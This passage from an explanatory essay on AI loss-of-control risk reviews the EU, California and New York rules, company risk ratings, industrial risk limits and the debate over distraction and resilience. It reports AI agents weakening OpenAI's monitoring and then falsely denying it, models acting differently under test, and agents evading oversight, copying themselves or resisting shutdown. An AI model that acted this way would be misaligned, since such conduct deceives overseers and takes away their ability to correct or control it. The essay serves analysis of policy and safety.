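3. It compares the model with risk tiers that it has defined itself, leaving a safety margin for errors such as tests that miss some of the model's abilities.
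4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Developers must define the tiers in measurable terms, based on what a model can do, and may also include estimates of risk. That is understandable, because a developer can test whether a model can copy itself to another server but can't test the probability of a catastrophe. The estimate from step 2 must still inform the decision, but the code does not set how much weight it should get. Two developers could mean very different probabilities by "unlikely". Each must justify its decision to the EU's AI Office, but no common limit applies to both.

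The code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. Under this principle, developers should consider where current trends in AI research and adoption are heading when they identify risks. This gives them more dangers to examine but doesn't forbid anything.

### California and New York

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two harms:

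- "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people"
- property damage or losses of "more than one billion dollars"

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

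The last of these covers loss of control, but only the active kind. People gradually handing over their decisions to AI systems would not count as a single incident. The only test of likelihood is "foreseeable and material", with no percentage specified.

Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework. They choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries matter for loss of control because a dangerous system may first operate in a company's own research.

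The duty to report incidents starts at a much lower level of harm. A "critical safety incident" includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", so one injured person is enough. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if this causes no harm, as long as the behaviour occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

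This wording could be hard to apply, as the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 show. One of them falsely denied what it had done, but only afterwards, so it is arguable whether it used deception to subvert the monitoring.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally set a threshold of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers amended the act in March 2026, and it now has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

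The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, mainly adds faster incident reporting and more supervision. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which covers the company's identity, owners and contacts but doesn't have to show that the model is safe.

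The thresholds in both states are far below the outcomes in the expert surveys. Fifty-one serious injuries would meet them, while extinction would mean eight billion deaths. But low thresholds have an advantage because smaller incidents are more common, and reports about them could start to build the record of failures that forecasters lack.

### What companies mean by "low" risk

Company frameworks also start with severity. One developer's framework covers risks that "could reasonably foreseeably cause large-scale harm", according to a comparison of two versions that METR (2025) posted. The framework's four main categories are the same as those in the European code. The company includes a risk because of the harm it could do, then works out when that risk becomes unacceptable.

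Anthropic publishes its risk ratings in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The wording closely matches the second premise of the argument from expected loss.

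The February rating covers autonomous actions by Claude Opus 4.6. It excludes harm in which people's bad intentions play a central role, and it isn't a forecast about future systems. Evan Hubinger, who reviewed the pilot report for Anthropic in 2025, therefore didn't contradict himself in 2026 when he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

METR (2026) reviewed the February report and agreed with the rating, but found several of the supporting claims weak. The reviewers would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but the company didn't have it when it decided to release the model. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical of a separate claim that the risk from AI systems automating research was also very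 low, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that claim.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company had become less sure of its "low" rating for automated research. Models scored so close to the maximum on its best tests that the results were not very informative.

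Like "implausible", these words alone don't show how likely a catastrophe is or how much the risk rose. A company could also call two risks "low" even if one might kill a million people and the other might kill everyone.

### A delay without an incident

The training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 is the clearest case of a company making a sacrifice because of a danger that had not yet appeared, since he said no incident had prompted it. The delay will last at least six weeks, until January. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

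Amodei had put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Someone who believes that doesn't need severity to make up for a low likelihood, so this isn't a clear example of the argument from severity in practice.

The AI Futures Project estimated that dangerous capabilities would be postponed by a median of two to three days, only about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The delay is probably this short partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. However, the estimate measures only delay, and Amodei's stated aim was to make the model safer. Six weeks of security work could do much more good than a three-day delay if it stopped someone from stealing the model, or no good if it failed.

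### Numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators of older technologies do set numerical targets for acceptable risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than a 1-in-10,000 chance per reactor per year of serious damage to the core, and less than 1 in 100,000 of a large early release of radioactivity. American and European aviation authorities tolerate a lower probability when a failure would do more harm. A fault that substantially reduces safety margins should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, one that could kill a few people once in 10 million, and one that could destroy the aircraft once in a billion.

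Some limits on risk give severity more weight than a calculation of expected loss would. The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants limits the chance of an accident that kills at least 10 people to 1 in 100,000 a year. For an accident that kills at least 100, the limit is 1 in 10 million. The larger accident kills ten times as many people but must be a hundred times less likely, so the guideline allows fewer expected deaths from it.

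The choice of limit is also partly political. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance at a single site exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The Dutch formula sets the limit for the same accident at 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter. SB 53 uses almost the same death threshold, but it requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" instead of setting a numerical probability.

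Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit is based on accident records. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators guessed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

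Nobody could confirm such a low rate by test flights alone, since that would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the measured failure rates of parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours.

Records can also show that operators have missed a safety limit. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered serious core damage, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is a rate of about one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American goal.

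AI developers can't do these calculations. They have no record of past losses of control, and their safeguards are unlikely to be independent, because whatever defeats a model's alignment training may also defeat a similar model that monitors it. Tests are also less reliable for AI models than for mechanical parts such as valves, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

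Aviation's treatment of software is a closer precedent. Regulators don't ask how likely software is to fail, because programs don't wear out at a measurable rate. The severity of a failure alone determines how carefully developers must work. The usual standard has 71 objectives for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft and 26 for software whose failure would be minor. But this approach relies on engineers tracing each requirement through to the finished code, which nobody can do for behaviour that a neural network learned in training.

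### Expert estimates beside the limits

The table converts some of the earlier estimates into yearly probabilities, assuming the risk is the same every year, and places them among the industrial limits.

| Event | Chance per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity | 1 in 1,200 | Median expert in 2026, 2% by 2050 |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 1 in 2,000 | Median AI researcher in 2023, 5% in 100 years |
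| Accident that kills at least 50 people | 1 in 5,000 | British limit for one site |
| Extinction from AI | 1 in 20,000 | Median superforecaster in 2022, 0.38% by 2100 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | 1 in 64,000 | Median sceptic in 2023, 0.12% by 2100 |
| Large early release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 | American goal for one reactor |
| Accident that kills at least 100 people | 1 in 10 million | Dutch guideline for one plant |
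| Existential catastrophe from AI | 1 in 77 million | Lowest sceptic in 2023, one in a million by 2100 |

The median sceptic puts the annual probability of an existential catastrophe from AI above the maximum that the American goal allows for a large radioactive release from one reactor. Only the lowest estimate is below the Dutch guideline for an accident that kills 100 people.

The estimates and the limits aren't directly comparable, because the estimates cover all the AI in the world and the limits apply to one site or reactor. If 400 reactors each just met the American goal, the chance of a large release somewhere would be about 1 in 250 a year. AI still compares badly, because a release from a reactor would kill far fewer people than any of the AI catastrophes in the table.

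A more serious problem is that the limits were never meant for harm on this scale. Extending the Dutch formula to eight billion deaths gives a limit below one in 10²² a year. Toby Ord estimates the risk of extinction from all natural causes at one in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million a year, which also exceeds that limit. And the estimates for AI are judgements, whereas an engineer applying for a licence has to support a number with failure rates. The table therefore does not justify the conclusion that AI is some number of times too dangerous.

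The comparison with nuclear reactors is better evidence about who should have to prove that a technology is safe enough. A reactor's operator must satisfy a regulator that the design is safe enough before starting the reactor. The European code has a similar provision for AI developers, except that they write the standard themselves.

### Assessing loss of control

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a review with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes assessing loss-of-control risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". The contributors think researchers can make these assessments more concrete by measuring the abilities a system would need to escape human control, such as copying itself, resisting shutdown and evading oversight. They found growing evidence of these abilities, but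 judged them still insufficient for loss of control.

Most such tests underestimate how badly a model can behave, because the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound. The worst case is even harder to find when a model recognises that it is being tested. Casper and Mindermann report that Apollo Research could not get reliable evidence of alignment from its tests of Claude 4.6, the generation whose risk Anthropic rated "very low but not negligible".

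The contributors also recommend the structured methods that engineers use in nuclear safety and flight control, which AI developers have not yet widely adopted. Developers could use these methods to build a "safety case", an argument that a system is safe, with its assumptions stated. Without failure data, many of the probabilities in that argument would still be judgements, as they are in Carlsmith's six premises. But writing it down would at least show developers which steps they could test.

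Loss of control may not require a failure, because people could release highly autonomous agents on purpose. Some existing agents already earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs, and the contributors report credible fears that such systems could become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". SB 53 refers to evading the control of a "developer or user", and it is doubtful whether this would cover an agent whose owner deliberately released it.

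## What attention to severe scenarios may cost

Someone can accept that loss of control would be terrible, and even that it is fairly likely, and still think it gets too much attention. Critics argue that this attention draws concern, money and law away from harms AI already causes, suits the companies that build AI, and can justify dangerous remedies. They add that other risks are severe too.

### The distraction objection

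In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which they listed as worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They thought it dangerous to "distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

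Gebru and colleagues objected to talk of "powerful digital minds" partly because it makes the AI system look responsible for what happens, when its builders are responsible. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their products generate.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later extended the criticism to the whole project of building artificial general intelligence. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says they trace the project's ideals to twentieth-century eugenics and believe its supporters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability while centralising power. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for a group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label explains anything.

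*Nature* made a similar argument about distraction in a 2023 editorial, which called for an end to "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee was more cautious. It considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, but it did not rule out a catastrophe. The article also raises an objection about whose suffering counts, since wealthy countries worry about a future disaster while people in poorer ones already live with the damage, such as the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered even before large language models.

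In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and colleagues test the objection. They reconstruct it as a claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The objection also needs the premise that these effects pull attention away from present harms.

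They find little support for these claims. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a better explanation for that than talk of extinction. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it covered only the largest models. Searches for AI ethics held steady or rose, and organisations working on it kept their funding.

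Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Interest in AI as a whole rose after ChatGPT's release, so steady interest in AI ethics could be a shrinking share of the total. The Californian example is also dated, since the state enacted SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk, in September 2025. Lawmakers there evidently found time for both subjects, but nobody knows which other bills they would have written if they hadn't worked on catastrophic risk.

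One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that Gebru and colleagues attacked. Swoboda and his co-authors nevertheless concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data helps reduce present harms but might do nothing to prevent loss of control.

Other measures help with both current harms and loss of control. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The disclosure rules that Gebru and colleagues want would help people investigate both a discriminatory hiring system and an agent that had evaded its developer.

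### What the experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024, that tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about present harms. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short lead text. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes are within ten years, and how significant they would be.

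The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, after a correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | First | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Same | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
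| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Same | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Same | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Same | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, as intended. Most of the ratings for immediate harm also rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from it. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

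The exception is the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, which was just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. It deserves some weight, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The published figures imply that the third experiment could have missed a fall of up to about 0.2 points, but probably not one of 0.42.

These results count against the idea that fear of one danger crowds out fear of another. But participants can give every danger a higher rating at once, while parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. Reading five headlines is also very different from seeing years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

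Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Those measures would not show how officials divide a budget either. A better test would follow the same agencies or funders over time to see whether new money for extreme risks came with cuts elsewhere. Hoes was suitably cautious in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

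### Who gains from the warnings

Warning that a product might end the world can make it sound more powerful. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accuses Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty and unreliable ones. She also thinks they are lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws, and calls the result "regulatory capture", meaning that companies control the rules that should restrain them. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption makes people overlook data centres and AI weapons while the executives get rich.

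Companies could gain from strict rules that small rivals can't afford to follow, or from weak rules that they write themselves. SB 53 doesn't fit the first possibility, because its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The second has more support, since both SB 53 and the European code of practice let developers set their own risk thresholds. But developers may have won that freedom through ordinary lobbying, and it would benefit a company whether or not it had ever warned of extinction.

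Frightening the public is an unlikely way to avoid regulation. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. They also cite a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. If the allegation is true, OpenAI was trying to control such warnings even though its chief executive had publicly signed one.

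People outside company leadership have also made personal sacrifices when giving warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company, and an Anthropic employee resigned with a warning in 2026. A sacrifice is good evidence that a warning is sincere but weaker evidence that it is right, because people also give up jobs for mistaken beliefs.

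An invented example shows how much a speaker's motive should matter. Suppose the head of an AI company has an 80% chance of warning of catastrophe, whether or not the danger is real. The warning then provides no evidence, and a listener who thought the risk was 5% should still think so. Now suppose an engineer who would lose their job by speaking out has a 20% chance of doing so if the danger is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. The engineer's warning should raise the listener's estimate from 5% to about 17%.

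A selfish motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. A warning would be evidence of safety only if people were more likely to give it when the danger was absent than when it was present. Motive also matters only when listeners rely on the speaker's word, and anyone can check Carlsmith's six premises without knowing who employs him.

The same caution applies to reassurance. Nick Clegg was president of global affairs at Meta, which builds AI systems, when he argued that current problems with AI deserve full attention. His job does not show that he was wrong. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price recommends ignoring attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm unless those attacks bear on their credibility. NASA managers were "appalled" when engineers advised delaying the *Challenger* launch, but their reaction had no bearing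 on whether the seals would hold.

Critics can also ask whether people who warn of extinction act as if they believe it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that the industry leaders who signed that year's statement on extinction should have shut down their data centres at once if they really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. No leading company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested that spring.

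This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects disaster within months. It is weaker against a developer who thinks the danger is years away, or who believes a more careless rival would carry on regardless. But a developer with no real concern about safety would also say that someone worse would build it. So a step that involves some sacrifice, such as Anthropic's six-week training delay, is better evidence of concern than another signature, although six weeks is a small sacrifice if the danger is as great as the company's leader thinks.

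### Remedies that concentrate power

If one runaway system could end humanity, governments might try to let as few people as possible build powerful AI. They could license a handful of companies, require them to keep their methods secret, and forbid them to release models that anyone can download and modify. Each measure would make it harder for a reckless developer to build a dangerous system, but would also give the remaining developers more power and make it harder for outsiders to find their mistakes.

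Secrecy weakens the evidence that the case for restriction depends on. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to use models capable of AI research only internally. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how dangerous such models are, regardless of whether companies keep them private for safety or for profit.

Better control over AI systems could make concentrated power more dangerous. A system that reliably obeys its owner will not escape human control, but it could help the owner spy on opponents or replace soldiers who might refuse an order. If a small group used such systems to rule permanently, that could also be an existential catastrophe, even though the AI remained fully under control. People who cite the severity of losing control to justify giving a few companies or governments exclusive control of AI therefore have to consider this outcome too.

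Extinction is so bad that almost any other harm looks small beside it, so the argument from severity is easy to abuse. A minister could use it to defend a permanent emergency law, just as Pascal's mugger used it to get a wallet. The protection in both cases is to ask how much the measure would lower the probability and what else it might do. As with restraint in general, the remedy can have a worst case as bad as the one it is meant to prevent.

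This doesn't count against every restriction. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, and calls for an aggressive policy response. For someone who believes that prediction, even a large increase in state power could be worth accepting, but someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has much more reason to fear the restrictions.

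### Resilience and its limits

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose a different emphasis. They announced a new research organisation, STABL, and placed it on a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change.

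Many AI executives take AI's power seriously but not the obstacles, which they expect superintelligence to overcome. Kapoor and colleagues think some of the industry's fiercest critics share this belief and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people recognize the obstacles but want to preserve existing institutions, for instance by resisting self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. The "missing quadrant" is for people who take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously.

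Kapoor and colleagues make this proposal because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, society can't depend on keeping AI in a few safe hands, or on every developer aligning every model. They want a broad set of defences, with alignment as only one part, and write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central".

Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that can still admit patients when its AI systems fail is more resilient than one that can't. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that the need for resilience is growing because American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect against the risks. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* says there are detailed plans for building and aligning powerful AI but little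 discussion of preparing society for it.

Resilience can limit the damage after people lose control, but it can also determine whether a failure counts as loss of control, which depends on how costly it is to regain control. In the earlier example, where many of the world's data centres are switched off for a month, the cost depends on how well hospitals, banks and power companies can manage without them. With good preparation, the shutdown could be expensive rather than catastrophic. The same preparation would help against cyberattacks and ordinary software faults, so it is worthwhile even to people who think an AI takeover is impossible.

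The obvious reply is that recovery requires survivors who can still act. Sceptics have suggested several points at which people could step in. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that humans would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. Others argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, so it would have a reason to protect people until machines ran the whole economy.

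Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any such step would work once a superintelligence existed. It could earn money in financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. It might also embed itself in power grids and payment systems, so that shutting it down would do enormous damage. They are more hopeful about stopping before anyone builds one, but people might not recognise when to stop, and competing developers might not agree to do so.

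This reply assumes a system so capable that it can overcome almost any defence. "AI as Normal Technology" denies that intelligence alone brings such power, and resilience could remove some of the system's advantages. Engineers and regulators are now making choices that partly determine how deeply AI is embedded in a power grid. Paper backups and manual controls would keep a shutdown feasible for longer, but they would not help against a system that had already killed most people or taken control of the weapons.

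The value of resilience therefore depends on which outcomes make up the risk. Experts A and B from the first section both gave loss of control a 10% chance, but Expert A thought extinction ten times as likely as Expert B did. Suppose one programme halves the chance of mass death short of extinction by making society more resilient, and another cuts the chance of extinction by a tenth through better alignment.

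| Expected deaths avoided | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience programme | 15 million | 9 million |
| Alignment programme | 16 million | 1.6 million |

Expert A would find the programmes almost equally good, while Expert B would strongly prefer resilience. Someone who agreed with Bensinger and colleagues and expected nearly every loss of control to end in extinction would see little point in the resilience programme.

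Institutions take years to reform, so the proposal works best if AI's effects arrive gradually. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that frontier AI agents had produced in a test of open-ended research. If agents soon become good at such research, society may have much less time to prepare than the proposal requires.

A related argument is that society doesn't need research on AI takeover because AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or malice, and ordinary precautions against those are enough to prevent a catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues answer that careful researchers working separately could still create a danger together if someone combined their results without noticing the risk. A defender can call that carelessness too. But if every disaster counts as human failing, the advice to prevent human failing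 is too vague to act on, and finding out which failings matter may require research on AI takeover.

### Choosing among severe risks

When the 2023 statement on extinction appeared, Covid-19 was still spreading, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised fears of nuclear war, and the climate was already warming. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* asked whether extinction from AI was equally pressing, and argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important.

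A distant danger can still be urgent if preparing for it takes a long time. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that early decisions about a technology can limit later choices. But these points apply to other risks too, since developing vaccines and negotiating arms treaties can take years.

Price's slogan, "big bang, low bar", means that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be to deserve serious attention. As a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk of extinction from AI, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights. Most estimates of AI risk are far above that, as are most estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. The principle is a good reason not to dismiss any of these risks, but it doesn't help decide which of them should get additional funding.

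To rank severe risks, a government would also need to know how likely each one is and how much spending would reduce it. Suppose that a severe pandemic and a loss of control over AI would each kill a billion people, and that their chances over the next decade are 3% and 1%. If $1 billion would remove a hundredth of either risk, it would save 300,000 expected lives if spent on pandemics and 100,000 if spent on AI. But if the same money would remove a twentieth of the AI risk, because fewer people have worked on it, spending it on AI would save 500,000 expected lives, more than spending it on pandemics.

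The ranking also depends on how fast AI progresses. The 2026 expert panel attributed a much larger share of the risk of a major catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid than if it is slow. The categories overlap too, because AI could help someone design a pathogen. Better disease surveillance would protect people whether the pathogen came from nature, a terrorist or an AI system that had escaped control, so it is a safer investment than it appears when each risk is considered alone. It would not protect people from an AI that seized power by other means.

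It would be easier to judge how much severe risks compete for money and research time if anyone knew how much each one received. No reliable total appears to exist for loss of control, partly because it is hard to decide what to count. Training a model to follow instructions improves a company's product and may also reduce the danger, so an accountant could count all of the cost as safety spending or none of it. Research on making models explain their reasoning raises the same problem.

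One known amount is the US National Science Foundation's $20 million in AI safety grants, less than a thousandth of the $25.2 billion that went into generative AI in a single year. One grant scheme can't represent a whole field, but the gap suggests that people worried about present harms and people worried about loss of control may be competing for money less with each other than with AI development. Until someone produces better accounts of spending, three claims will remain largely untested: that loss of control is neglected, that it takes money from work on present harms, and that resilience is more neglected than either.
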